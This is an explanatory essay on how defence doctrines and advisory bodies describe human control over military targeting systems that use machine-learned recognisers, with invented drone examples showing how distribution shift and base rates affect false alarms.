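# Human control and human–machine teaming in targeting systems that learn

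## Targeting, autonomy and machine learning: the background

Targeting is the military process of choosing what to attack and matching a response to it. Some weapons have carried out parts of that process by themselves for about half a century. Aegis and Patriot, two American air-defence systems, can under set conditions select and fire on an incoming missile or aircraft without a person triggering each shot. Engineers wrote the rules that this older software follows, and they can usually trace what it did after an accident. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, argued in 2026 that the newer systems are different in kind. Developers train these systems on examples instead of writing rules for tasks such as telling a tank from a lorry.

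Armed forces use a few categories to describe the human's role in targeting systems. The machine may assist a person who decides, share a task with people as a team, strike targets a person has selected, or select and strike targets while a person supervises. These categories are easier to understand if one knows which decisions an attack involves and when each is made.

### The targeting cycle

American doctrine divides targeting into six phases, set out in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). The syllabus of the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Familiarization Course* (2026) still follows them. First, the commander sets objectives, priorities and the criteria for identifying a target. Analysts then study and rank possible targets, and planners work out which weapons could have the wanted effect. The commander approves, rejects or amends the draft target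 list, and orders go out. Units plan and fly the mission, and analysts then assess what it achieved. Other armed forces divide the cycle differently. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several national doctrines into four phases (goals, identification of targets, execution and assessment) and adds that in practice the phases overlap and loop back.

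People make many of the targeting decisions before anything takes off. During the mission they follow a shorter sequence, which military doctrine calls find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In an invented example, an army sends an armed drone over farmland to look for enemy armoured vehicles. The drone carries a camera, two missiles and a learned recogniser, which is software trained on example images to pick out armoured vehicles. An operator at a ground station watches the video over a radio link. The commander has approved the area, the hours of the flight and the type of target.

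In the find step, the recogniser marks a shape at the edge of a wood. A person or software then has to sort this detection. The doctrine allows several outcomes, including discarding the object, putting it on a no-strike list, observing it for longer, or treating it as a potential target. A person can decide at this point, but with many detections an hour, it is clearly tempting to let software do the sorting.

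In the fix step, the camera zooms in to establish what the object is and exactly where it is. The step should end in what the military calls positive identification, which a person can confirm or reject.

During tracking, the drone keeps the vehicle in view while the operator mostly watches. If the drone loses the vehicle, the fix has to start again, and perhaps the search as well.

Most of the approving happens in the "target" step. Operations staff check the vehicle against the commander's guidance, the law of war, the rules of engagement and the lists of restricted targets. They estimate the harm to nearby people and buildings and choose a weapon. Someone with the required authority then approves the attack.

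In the engage step, the order goes to the unit, which must receive and understand it before the drone fires. The doctrine requires checks on the target's identity to continue throughout the engagement, so a person can still stop the attack if a school bus pulls up, provided the weapon still accepts commands.

Assess: the operator looks at the damage and reports. After a confirmed miss, a commander may authorise a second strike.

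The Joint Chiefs of Staff also describe a shortcut in which an aircraft with both sensors and weapons may complete all of these steps alone, "with a much abbreviated coordination and approval process". When a crew flies that aircraft, the crew identifies the target. If a recogniser replaces the crew, designers and commanders must deliberately keep every point at which a person could have decided, approved, watched or stopped, or it will be lost.

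Militaries can use software at many of these points. Blanchard and Bruun find decision aids, which give a person information or recommendations, in use or close to use at stages from drawing up target lists to assessing damage. Autonomous weapons act only in the execution phase. Even then, people still make a general decision in advance about the type of target, and the weapon applies it to a particular object. In the drone example, the commander decides on "armoured vehicles, in this area, this afternoon", and a recogniser can take over the separate decision about whether the shape by the wood is an armoured vehicle.

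The split between general and particular decisions is one reason Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, argued that any analysis of human control should start from how militaries actually target. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020), in *The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force*, trace decisions at the strategic, operational and tactical levels, each of which may influence the others. The split also explains some misunderstandings in the debate, since a general can truthfully claim that humans decided on an attack even when a critic is right that no human decided to hit a particular vehicle.

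### Automation, autonomy and the loop

The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) distinguishes automated systems from autonomous ones, though the two words mean much the same in ordinary speech. An automated system follows rules that permit no deviation. A system has autonomy when someone delegates a decision to it within set bounds and it can put together and choose among courses of action to reach a goal. For example, a drone that flies between fixed waypoints and photographs whatever lies below is automated, while one that is ordered to search farmland and works out its own route, changing it when cloud comes in, has some autonomy. The Board adds that no machine or person is autonomous in the strict sense, and prefers to speak of autonomous capabilities.

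Others define autonomy more loosely. Scharre (2015), in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, calls it, at its simplest, the ability to perform a task without human input. He blames much of the confusion on using one word for three things: the machine's relationship to its human controller, its complexity, and the task it performs. These vary independently. A landmine and a toaster are about equally simple, and both run unsupervised once set, but the landmine's task is to kill people and the toaster's is to brown bread. It therefore makes little sense to call a whole machine autonomous without naming the task. The drone might fly and recognise vehicles by itself and still have no power to fire.

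For the relation between machine and controller there are three stock phrases:

- In the loop: the machine does part of a task, then stops and waits for a person before it goes on.
- On the loop: the machine does the whole task while a person watches and can step in.
- Out of the loop: the machine does the whole task and no person can step in.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these phrases to the US Department of Defense's weapon categories: semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous. The match is imperfect. A "fire and forget" missile counts as semi-autonomous, and so as "in the loop", because a person selected its target, but it does not wait for human approval after launch. On-the-loop control can also be weaker than most readers would assume from the description "a person can step in". The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses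 the term for overseeing a system that runs too fast or handles too much for people to keep up with. People are not expected to catch an error before it happens, though they may be able to switch the system off or change its behaviour afterwards.

The Pentagon's categories depend on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, and hardly at all on how sophisticated the machine is. A weapon running on rigid rules could therefore count as autonomous even though the Defense Science Board would call its software automated. The same hardware can also fall into more than one category. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of Patriot, which has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target, and an auto-fire mode, in which the system does. The invented drone could likewise operate under any of the categories with the same recogniser, depending on its settings and orders.

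### How software learns to recognise a target

A learned recogniser is trained on labelled examples. People collect images and mark what is in them, often by drawing a box around each object and naming it. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) used a military dataset of 3,316 video frames with 10,683 labelled people and vehicles, including T-72 tanks and BMP-1 infantry fighting vehicles. Partners in a European defence project had recorded the video from drones and the ground in France and Norway.

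The next step is to train the recogniser, a mathematical function that takes in an image and outputs an answer. The function has a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. A training program measures how far each answer is from the human label and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times over the whole collection. The finished parameters are the recogniser's only "rule", and reading them does not reveal what the function responds to.

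Developers then test the recogniser on images they kept out of training, and the resulting accuracy figure can be interpreted only if the task and the test images are known. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a network with 30 passes through 3,671 radar images of ten military vehicle types and tested it on 3,203 images taken from a slightly different angle. It named the right type 99.1% of the time, though part of that success came from the ground around the vehicles. In Liezenga and colleagues' study, the models had never trained on the military images, and the best of them scored close to 30% on average precision, a measure out of 100 that falls with missed objects, false detections and badly placed boxes. The study also merged tanks, army trucks and family cars into a single class, "vehicle", so even a perfect score would not have shown that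 a model could tell a tank from a car.

In use, the recogniser computes a confidence score for each object, such as 0.83 for "armoured vehicle". Developers must check scores against outcomes before anyone can assume that 83 of every 100 objects with that score are armoured vehicles, and the assumption holds only in conditions like those of the check. Someone also has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system reports a target.

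Wherever the threshold is set, the recogniser can report a target where there is none (a false alarm, or false positive) or fail to report a real one (a miss, or false negative). *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) recounts that radar engineers came to judge detectors by two corresponding rates. The probability of detection is the share of real targets that the system reports, and the probability of false alarm is the share of non-targets that it reports as targets.

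Some invented figures for the drone show how the two rates interact. Suppose 1,000 objects pass under the camera, of which 20 are armoured vehicles and 980 are other things, such as tractors, lorries and sheds. At a threshold of 0.6, the recogniser reports 90% of the armoured vehicles and wrongly reports 2% of the other objects. That gives 18 correct reports, two misses and about 20 false alarms. More than half of the reports are wrong despite the low false-alarm rate, because other objects far outnumber armoured vehicles. If raising the threshold to 0.85 lowers the rates to 70% and 0.5%, there are 14 correct reports and about five false alarms, but six armoured vehicles go unreported.

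Unless a recogniser separates tanks from tractors perfectly, no threshold can eliminate both missed tanks and false alarms. Whoever sets the threshold decides before the flight how many wrongly reported tractors to accept for each tank found, when nobody has yet seen the objects. Blanchard and Bruun point out that a false alarm from a decision aid causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, attacks the tractor unless something prevents it.

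### Frozen models, retrained models and learning in use

"A system that learns" can mean three things, and the differences matter for everything about control.

A frozen model has finished learning before anyone uses it. Its parameters stay fixed in the field, so the same image always produces the same score, apart from small hardware effects. If the drone's recogniser is wrong about the shape by the wood, it would have made the same mistake on the test range if the testers had shown it the same image.

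Developers update a retrained model between missions and then freeze it again. One example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone footage. ARI reports that its image software had learned from American operations in the Middle East and Afghanistan and was of little use over Ukraine after the Russian invasion, so satellite images of Ukraine were added to the training data. Retraining can also make a model worse at some tasks. When Liezenga and colleagues further trained their models on civilian drone footage of Chinese cities, the models got better at finding objects from the air but worse at finding them from the ground. An army that retrained its drone software in this way and also used it on tanks would improve detection from the drones but worsen it from the tanks.

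Learning in use means that the software changes its own parameters during the mission. Scharre gives the example of a thermostat that learns its owner's habits. If the drone adjusted its recogniser after each vehicle the operator confirmed, two drones that were identical at take-off could differ by the time they landed, and neither would match the version that testers had approved. Some radar detectors adapt without learning in this sense. They shift their threshold as the background changes, to keep the false-alarm rate constant, but they follow a formula that an engineer wrote and can check.

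### Definitions that advise

Several of the definitions above come from defence advisory bodies, which are panels of outside scientists, engineers and former officials who study a question at a government's request and write recommendations. The Defense Science Board, a federal committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, says in its study that its conclusions do not necessarily represent the department's official position. Its definitions are influential because officials read and borrow from them, but no commander or manufacturer has to follow them. The weapon categories, however, come from a Pentagon directive that US forces must follow, issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an update was pending in 2026, and people routinely conflate the categories.

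These terms, whether advisory or binding, classify machines by what the person and the machine each do, and they work best when everyone knows beforehand how the machine will behave. The drone learned in training what counts as an armoured vehicle, and the next round of training may change that. It is therefore unclear whether categories written for predictable machines still describe who decides.

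## How defence advisory bodies define the human's role

### Numbered scales

Engineers were grading machines by how much they did without a person long before the Pentagon had weapon categories. The grades are usually called levels of automation or levels of autonomy. The best-known set comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people control underwater vehicles, and especially their arms and sensors, from a distance. The tasks were underwater search and the recovery and handling of objects, which is a long way from choosing what to bomb. In the wording that later researchers usually quote, the ten levels run as follows:

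1. The computer offers no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options down to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then tells the person.
8. It acts, and tells the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and its program determines whether the person hears about it.
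10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

The invented drone is at level 5 if it asks its operator to approve each armoured vehicle before it fires, and at level 6 if it fires after ten seconds unless the operator objects. These adjacent levels differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. If the operator is distracted or the radio link has failed, the drone misses the chance to strike at level 5 but fires at level 6.

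A single number also leaves out a lot, because the drone does several jobs at once. In 2000 the engineering psychologists Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split the work into four functions, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. The drone gathers video with almost no help and labels objects by itself, so it scores high on the first two. It scores low on the third as long as the operator decides, and high on the fourth because the missile guides itself to the vehicle.

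That description is more accurate than "level 5", though the four functions are less separate than they look. The recogniser's threshold determines which vehicles the operator hears about, so a machine that officially only analyses makes part of the choice by leaving some vehicles out.

Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published level descriptions more seriously than he and his colleagues expected. The US armed forces were among those who took the descriptions seriously.

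### The case for abandoning levels

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) came from a request to find out why the Pentagon was making so little use of autonomy. The Board concluded that scales ranking systems by level of autonomy were part of the reason. Its task force had seen the services, and even groups within one service, spend time and money on competing definitions of autonomy and on roadmaps for developing it in stages. A typical roadmap treated the levels as steps to complete in order, such as building a level 4 vehicle and then a level 5 one.

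In the Board's view, this misread Sheridan. He wanted a vocabulary for describing how a person and a computer share work at a given moment in a mission. The roadmaps treated his descriptions as properties of a vehicle, as if each vehicle stayed at one level for the whole flight and each higher level was harder to build.

On a real mission, a drone can navigate by itself while one person operates its camera and another approves its strikes. It is then operating at several levels of autonomy at once, and the mixture changes when something unexpected happens. The Board saw a continuum between full human control and broad delegation, with no natural steps along it.

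The Board's main complaint was that the scales lead designers to focus on what the computer can do. A team aiming for "level 7" tends to neglect the displays and tools that would let an operator see whether the machine is still pursuing the right goal. The Board blamed this habit for brittle designs, which work well in expected conditions but fail abruptly outside them. Extra people then had to make up for the designs' shortcomings. The Board also thought that talk of levels fed fears of machines running out of control, even though it considered machines no more fully autonomous than soldiers.

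The criticism is convincing against schemes that give a whole vehicle a single level. It is weaker against the four-function version of 2000, which already lets a machine be at different levels for different jobs. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended that version and argued that simplifying some parts of the underlying model and elaborating others could meet some of the objections to its use in design. The National Academies also kept levels, but defined a level as the authority that people grant to automation "for a given task or function", which avoids most of what the Board disliked.

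The Pentagon also kept using the word. The terms of reference for the Board's next study asked it to consider "varying levels of autonomy for specific missions", according to a 2016 summary in *Autonomous Horizons* by Zacharias, who was then the US Air Force's chief scientist.

The Board's alternative vocabulary has its own weakness, because its terms are too broad. The Board counted any capability that people delegate to a machine as autonomous, including an autopilot holding a heading. It also held that human operators supervise every autonomous system at some level. That is true if setting limits in advance counts as supervision, but then "supervised" does not distinguish an operator who is ready to abort from a programmer who is no longer involved, and that difference matters for a weapon.

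### Three views and five trade-offs

The Board proposed replacing levels with a framework of questions that designers and buyers should answer openly for each system. Under this framework, they look at a design in three ways.

The cognitive echelon view divides the thinking by rank in the chain of command. The operator of a vehicle handles its movement, sensors, communications and condition. A section or team leader plans the mission, changes the plan and coordinates several vehicles. The mission commander assesses the wider situation and prepares for things going wrong. Software can take over or share work at any rank. In the drone's case, it might steer the camera for the operator, divide the farmland among four drones for the section leader, and warn the commander that the enemy armour has probably moved on. The Board found that most of the effort so far had gone into the lowest rank.

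The mission dynamics view follows the same division of work over time, from preparation to the end of the mission. A drone may take off, fly its route and land by itself, yet need a person if the weather worsens or a new target appears. The Board expected people and computers to swap roles repeatedly as conditions changed, so a design document that specifies one division of labour for the whole flight is incomplete.

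The third view deals with what a system loses when designers add autonomy to it. The Board named five trade-offs:

- Fitness is the balance between the best performance in expected conditions and the ability to cope with surprises. A recogniser tuned to vehicles on summer farmland may do very well there and badly in snow.
- Plans involve a balance between efficiency and thoroughness. Software that follows a search route efficiently may not check whether the reason for the route still holds.
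- Impact concerns whether one unit makes the decisions or several units share them. Giving a drone more freedom helps when the radio link is poor, but people elsewhere find it harder to keep track of what it is doing.
- Perspectives are local or global. A camera zoomed in on one vehicle gives a good view of the vehicle and a poor one of the road behind it.
- Responsibility, in the Board's sense, is the balance between short-term and long-term goals, and it includes who carries which task and which risk.

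Most of the Board's evidence came from the Predator, the armed reconnaissance drone that US forces flew over Iraq and Afghanistan. Using unmanned aircraft moved the human work elsewhere and increased it. Planners had expected to keep about 20 patrols of these aircraft in the air, but commanders came to ask for 85 around the clock. It was not unusual for 170 people to support a single patrol. The extra video from Predators required 30% more analysts, yet only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot.

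The Board listed some warning signs for the responsibility trade-off that matter more for weapons than for cameras. They include avoidable friendly-fire deaths, failures that investigators attributed to human error, and units passing risk or blame for the machine to one another.

The framework is useful to the people who design and buy such systems, but much less useful to a commander or lawyer who has to know whether a person decided on a particular strike. *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems* (Murphy and Shields, 2012), a briefing by the task force's two chairs on its findings, includes a chart of functions that people and computers might share, such as planning, navigation, fault detection, communications and "sensors and weapons management". The Board wanted every division of labour to be explicit, but the chart includes approving an attack, the most contentious function,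 under "sensors and weapons management" instead of listing it separately.

Its influence on research was more visible. According to Zacharias, four areas that the Board recommended for emphasis shaped how the Pentagon organised its autonomy research: collaboration between people and systems, machine perception, large-scale teaming, and testing.

### Autonomy at rest, autonomy in motion

In 2016 the Defense Science Board narrowed its 2012 definition of autonomy by also requiring a system to choose among courses of action. An autopilot, which had counted as autonomous under the earlier definition, was now considered automated.

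The 2016 study also divided autonomous systems into two kinds. Autonomy at rest operates only in software, such as a planning tool or an expert advisory system. Autonomy in motion operates in the physical world, such as a robot or a self-driving vehicle. A program at headquarters that sorts the drone's video and suggests where to search next is autonomy at rest, and the drone that flies there by itself is autonomy in motion.

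Whether a system is "at rest" has little to do with who decides on an attack, so the label does not mean the system is safer. "At rest" software that draws up target lists at headquarters may influence hundreds of strikes, while a drone that flies itself but only takes photographs influences none directly.

The Board's account of who does what over the system's life is more useful for a system that learns. People do most of the work in the design stage, setting the boundaries of what the machine may do and the range of rules of engagement under which it will operate. People and the machine share the work of development. People define how the system should behave across a range of missions and train it, while the machine learns behaviours for standard and unplanned situations.

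The Board left open whether a deployed machine would be limited to what it had learned in training or would keep learning during the mission within set bounds. In either case, people would set the mission's parameters, and only people could change those parameters or the rules of engagement.

This division of authority is sensible and fairly clear for rules written in words, but it is less clear for a learned recogniser. Suppose the rule of engagement is "armoured vehicles only", and the drone adjusts its recogniser during the flight so that it also reports tractors with a front loader as armoured vehicles. The rule's wording is the same, but the machine has changed which objects the rule covers in practice, and the Board's division of authority does not settle whether it was allowed to do so. The study did warn that systems which learn would change beyond what their original testing covered.

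The Board also gave "in the loop" and "on the loop" its own meanings. In its diagram, a person in the loop confirms the machine's actions and refuses any that fall outside its designed limits or the situation it was meant for. A person on the loop can allow such actions, so that the team can "take advantage of evolving opportunities". This person can therefore also let the machine go further than its designers intended, whereas most writers describe the role as stopping the machine. For a learned recogniser, going further means operating in conditions where it has the least training data.

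### The Third Offset list

While the Board was finishing that study, its ideas were already reaching a wider audience through Robert Work, then the US Deputy Secretary of Defense. Work was promoting the "Third Offset", a plan to preserve America's advantage in conventional war against Russia and China. The first two offsets had been battlefield nuclear weapons in the 1950s and precision-guided weapons from the 1970s. At a conference in Washington, Work (2015), in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, named five building blocks for the third:

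- Learning machines, which sift intelligence for signs of an attack or respond where people are too slow, as in cyber defence and missile defence.
- Human–machine collaboration, in which a computer helps a person make better decisions. His examples were the F-35 pilot's helmet, which displays data from all around the aircraft, and two amateurs with three computers who beat grandmasters and machines at chess in 2005.
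- Assisted human operations, meaning wearable electronics, head-up displays and perhaps exoskeletons.
- Human–machine combat teaming, in which crewed and uncrewed vehicles operate together, such as the Army's Apache helicopter and Gray Eagle drone.
- Network-enabled weapons, hardened against jamming and cyber attack, such as a small guided bomb modified to work without GPS.

Work used two of the terms on this list, "collaboration" and "assisted", differently from how they are used today. A machine that recommends targets while a person decides on each one is best described as working in assisted mode, but Work called this "collaboration". He used "assisted" for equipment that soldiers wear, which he compared to the beeping of a car reversing towards a wall. In collaborative mode, people and machines share a task as a team and adjust to each other. Work's closest term for this was "combat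 teaming".

Other sources used these terms differently. Breaking Defense's *Centaur Army*, a report on a speech he gave a month earlier, used "human-machine teaming" for the whole approach, including decision aids. Zacharias, who based his slides on the December speech, labelled both decision aids and combat teaming "human-machine collaboration" and distinguished them in brackets. A contractor who promised the Pentagon "human-machine collaboration" in 2016 could therefore have meant either a better map display or two aircraft operating together in combat.

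The label for the fifth item varied even more, and the wording matters more here. Work first described these weapons as "semi-autonomous", but a few minutes later in the same speech, when he summed up his list, he called them "autonomous weapons". Zacharias's slides use "semi-autonomous". A year later, in the transcript of the Brookings Institution's *Investing in the Future of U.S. Defense During a Time of Transition* (2016), Work called the item "better autonomous weapons". A Pentagon directive, by then four years old, treats the two terms as different categories with different approval rules.

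At that second event, Work explained his idea with a story from the Pacific War. An American air group commander off Saipan told his pilots to attack an aircraft carrier if they found one, otherwise a battleship, then a heavy cruiser, and so on. Work said people would give autonomous machines the same sort of ranked list. The human "designates the targets" and sets the priorities, and the machine carries them out.

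But the commander in the story chose only the kinds of ship to target, and the pilots chose the actual ships. If a weapon replaces the pilots, whether a person has "selected the target" depends on how specific a selection has to be.

Another of Work's examples from the 2015 speech involves learning. Seven missiles fly at a group of warships, and one detects a defensive measure that is not in its library. It reports this over the network to a learning machine, which suggests a response. A mission commander adjusts the plan and changes the software of the next seven missiles before they launch. The weapons are updated between salvos with a person involved, and do not alter themselves in flight. This is similar to retraining a model, but with minutes available for the update instead of months. Work did not say how anyone would test the new software in that time.

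### Other advisory bodies

The Third Offset was a programme for winning a military competition, and its list of technologies was not meant as a set of rules. Later bodies approached the human's role in other ways.

In a 2022 study of how people and AI work together, the National Academies defined a human–AI team as one or more people and one or more AI systems that must collaborate and coordinate to complete a task. The study's glossary defines autonomy as the ability to respond to situations that nobody explicitly programmed or anticipated in the design. This is a more demanding test than the Defense Science Board's 2012 definition. It also differs from the Board's 2016 definition, which a planning program could meet by choosing among courses of action that its designers had foreseen.

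Their glossary also distinguishes adaptable automation, in which a person changes how much the machine does during a mission, from adaptive automation, in which the system makes that change, for instance when it detects that the person is overloaded. An adaptive version of the drone might begin by asking the operator to approve each vehicle, then switch to a ten-second veto when more than five vehicles appear at once. The operator would be at level 5 in quiet periods and level 6 in busy ones, and so would have less control over each strike when mistakes are most likely. A description that assigns such a system to one category also needs to state whether a person or the system can change that category.

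Two American bodies set conditions instead of sorting the human's role into categories. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of technology executives and academics that advises the Secretary of Defense, recommended five ethical principles for military AI in 2019. One was that people should exercise appropriate levels of judgement and remain responsible for what AI systems do. Another was that a deployed system showing unintended behaviour should be capable of "human or automated" disengagement. This wording allows an automated safeguard, which may be the only practical option when events move too fast for an operator.

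The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up, concluded in 2021 that properly designed and tested autonomous weapons could be used lawfully, provided that a human commander or operator authorised their use. It opposed a worldwide ban. A commander can meet the commission's condition by authorising the weapon's use once, before launch, for every target it may later find.

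*Autonomous weapon systems* (2015), a joint report by two Dutch advisory councils, the AIV for international affairs and the CAVV for international law, required "meaningful human control" over every use of autonomous weapons and stressed the human part in the decisions that lead up to deployment. It defined an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets matching predefined criteria without human intervention, after a person has decided to deploy it knowing that nobody can stop the attack once it has begun.

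AIV and CAVV's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021), an update requested by the government, kept their earlier definition but took a harder line. It concluded that fully autonomous weapons could not be deployed in accordance with the laws of war, so states must prohibit them, and that semi-autonomous weapons needed better regulation. "Semi-autonomous" here means roughly anything short of full autonomy, whereas the Pentagon's category depends on whether an operator selected the target. The Dutch government replied, in the official record Officiële Bekendmakingen, that states had agreed neither on a definition of an autonomous weapon nor on the line between full and partial autonomy. Without that agreement, a ban on only fully autonomous weapons is hard to negotiate.

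France's Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the armed forces minister, published an opinion in 2021 that defined a fully autonomous lethal weapon by two criteria. The weapon can change its own operating rules, particularly for engaging targets, beyond a fixed framework of use, and it can decide on actions without any assessment of the situation by human command. None of the other bodies included the first criterion in their definitions. The committee advised France to renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted weapons with some autonomous functions, under certain conditions.

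### One drone under eight schemes

Two versions of a drone that strikes armoured vehicles illustrate the differences. In the first, the drone recognises a vehicle and the operator approves the strike. In the second, the drone strikes any armoured vehicle it recognises in the area, while the operator watches and can call off an attack. Both versions use the same frozen model to recognise vehicles.

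| Scheme | The operator approves each strike | The drone strikes unless stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Ten levels, 1978 | Level 5 | Level 6 if it waits for a veto, level 7 if it acts and then reports |
| Four functions, 2000 | High on analysis, low on decision | High on both |
| Framework of 2012 | No level: machine identifies, person approves | No level: machine identifies and chooses, person monitors |
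| Definitions of 2016 | In motion, person in the loop | In motion, person on the loop |
| Third Offset, 2015–16 | "Collaboration", as a decision aid | "Autonomous" or "semi-autonomous" weapon |
| Human–AI team glossary, 2022 | Supervisory control | Supervisory control if the operator can keep up, otherwise on-the-loop control |
| Dutch councils, 2015 and 2021 | Not an autonomous weapon | Not one either, as long as the operator can stop an attack |
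| French committee, 2021 | Partly autonomous | Partly autonomous |

The schemes classify the first version of the drone fairly similarly. Their ratings of the second range from near the top of a ten-point scale to "not an autonomous weapon", mostly because they give different weight to the operator's power to stop an attack. Under the Dutch definition, that power is enough to exclude the drone from the category. The Pentagon's directive treats a weapon of this kind as autonomous but supervised. A Dutch and an American official could therefore agree on every fact about the drone and still disagree about whether a ban on autonomous weapons would cover it.

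They could also disagree about whether stopping an attack is realistic. The Dutch test depends on whether the operator is able to stop the attack, but an operator may have a working abort button and only three seconds to press it. The National Academies' glossary handles this better because the right term depends on whether the operator can keep up. The right term for the same drone may therefore change when the fields fill with vehicles.

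If the second drone learns in use and adjusts its recogniser after each strike, its place in most rows of the table does not change. It remains at level 6 or 7, in motion, with a person on the loop, even though by the afternoon it may be attacking things it would have ignored in the morning. The Board's 2016 definitions allow this if the learning stays within bounds. Only the French definition gives a reason to look at the drone again, and it is uncertain how that definition would apply. It depends on whether a shift in a few million parameters changes the weapon's "operating rules", and whether an operator watching a screen counts as an assessment by human command.

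## What changes when the machine learns

The schemes for describing the human's role disagree about a good deal, but they all sort a weapon by what the person does and what the machine does. A label of that kind is informative only if four assumptions hold:

- The division of tasks is stable, so an operator who approves each strike at the start of a mission is still doing so at the end.
- The person can predict the machine well enough to know what is likely to follow from launching it or accepting its advice.
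- The target description covers the same objects for the person and the machine. If the order is "armoured vehicles", the software reports the things the commander had in mind.
- The approval attaches to a fixed configuration, so the version that testers and lawyers examined is the version that flies.

These assumptions were fairly safe for a weapon that followed written rules. The one about target descriptions is still standard among lawyers. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reports a widespread working assumption that autonomous weapons do not define their own sets of targets. Operators set a target profile, and the weapon looks for objects that match it. If the profile is the signal of a particular type of radar, an engineer can read and check it. With a learned recogniser, nobody can directly compare the commander's description, "armoured vehicle", with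 the several million parameters the drone uses to identify one.

### Frozen models

A frozen model seems like the easy case because the approved version is the one in use and the software doesn't move tasks between the operator and the machine. But the other two assumptions are a problem.

Opacity undermines the shared target description. ARI treats it as inherent to how neural networks work, something even their designers may be unable to overcome. Researchers can still probe a network from outside by changing its input. Shaya took radar images on which a network had identified the correct military vehicle 99.1% of the time and blanked out the middle of each, removing the vehicle and leaving only a thin frame of ground around the edge. A network trained and tested on these frames still identified the correct vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Radar specialists have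 known since the mid-2000s that the background can reveal the vehicle in these images, but the details of the original data collection that might explain why are not public.

That experiment proves only that a shortcut was available, but in a second test a network used it. The test used *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), a newer collection of radar images of 40 civilian vehicle types in five kinds of scene. Shaya trained a network on vehicles standing on sandstone and bare soil, then tested it on the same types in a city, a factory site and woodland. Accuracy fell from 96.8% to 22.8%. When Shaya hid the background, accuracy in the new scenes rose to 30.8%, so the background had caused part of the loss. Most of the loss remained and must have other causes. *ATRNet-STAR* points to buildings whose shadows hide part of a vehicle and trees whose radar echoes overlap with it.

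A commander who orders a strike on a certain type of vehicle means that type wherever it is, but this network identified it partly by the soil underneath.

The fall in accuracy is an effect of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model trained on and what it meets in the field. The fall is large in every recent study that measures it on this sort of task. *ATRNet-STAR* compared ten recognition methods. The best scored 96.4% when the test images came from the same conditions as the training images, but when the scene changed, all ten scored between 12.9% and 33.6%. The paper reported finding no good method for handling changes of scene or viewing angle.

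A change in viewing angle alone can cause much of the drop in accuracy. Shaya trained networks on radar images taken from one or more elevation angles, keeping the total amount of data the same, and tested them at angles they had not seen. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Pretraining on more data did not help with the change of scene. A model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images scored 16.8% in the new scenes and relied on the background more than the ordinary network did.

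Infrared detectors show the same pattern. In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) trained a vehicle detector on infrared images from three drone datasets. They measured it with a stricter version of average precision, which requires the predicted boxes to fit the vehicles more closely. The detector scored 63.3 out of 100 on unseen images from those datasets, 50.8 on a new dataset with a similar view, and 25.6 on one filmed from 5 to 20 metres up instead of mostly 40 to 120.

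On the same measure, none of the models that Liezenga and colleagues tried on their military footage reached 10 for small objects seen from the air. These scores understate the models' performance a little. Some were lower because the models' boxes left out a tank's gun barrel, which hardly matters if the aim is only to detect the tank. Fielded military systems may also do better than research models, since their developers can train them on more relevant images. But the size of the drop in performance depends on how far the field differs from the training data, and an army going to war somewhere new cannot know that in advance.

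Distribution shift therefore also weakens the assumption that a person can predict what the machine will do. An operator who has watched the recogniser work well over summer farmland has good grounds to expect the same there again, but less reason to expect it over other terrain. ARI gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do poorly over Germany or Russia because the landscape looks different. ARI argues that a targeting model in this position gives wrong answers with high confidence, and that neither the operator nor the system can reliably spot them at the time.

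### The same alert in two places

Distribution shift can happen when only the proportion of tanks to tractors changes, even if every tank and tractor looks exactly as it did in training.

Suppose a recogniser catches 95% of tanks and wrongly flags 5% of other vehicles as tanks. It first flies near the front, where one vehicle in ten is a tank, and then in the rear, where one in a hundred is. It scans 10,000 vehicles in each area.

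| | One vehicle in ten is a tank | One in a hundred is a tank |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks present | 1,000 | 100 |
| Tanks flagged | 950 | 95 |
| Other vehicles flagged | 450 | 495 |
| Total alerts | 1,400 | 590 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 68% | 16% |

The software and its error rates are the same in both columns, but the object that triggers an alert is probably a tank near the front and probably something else in the rear.

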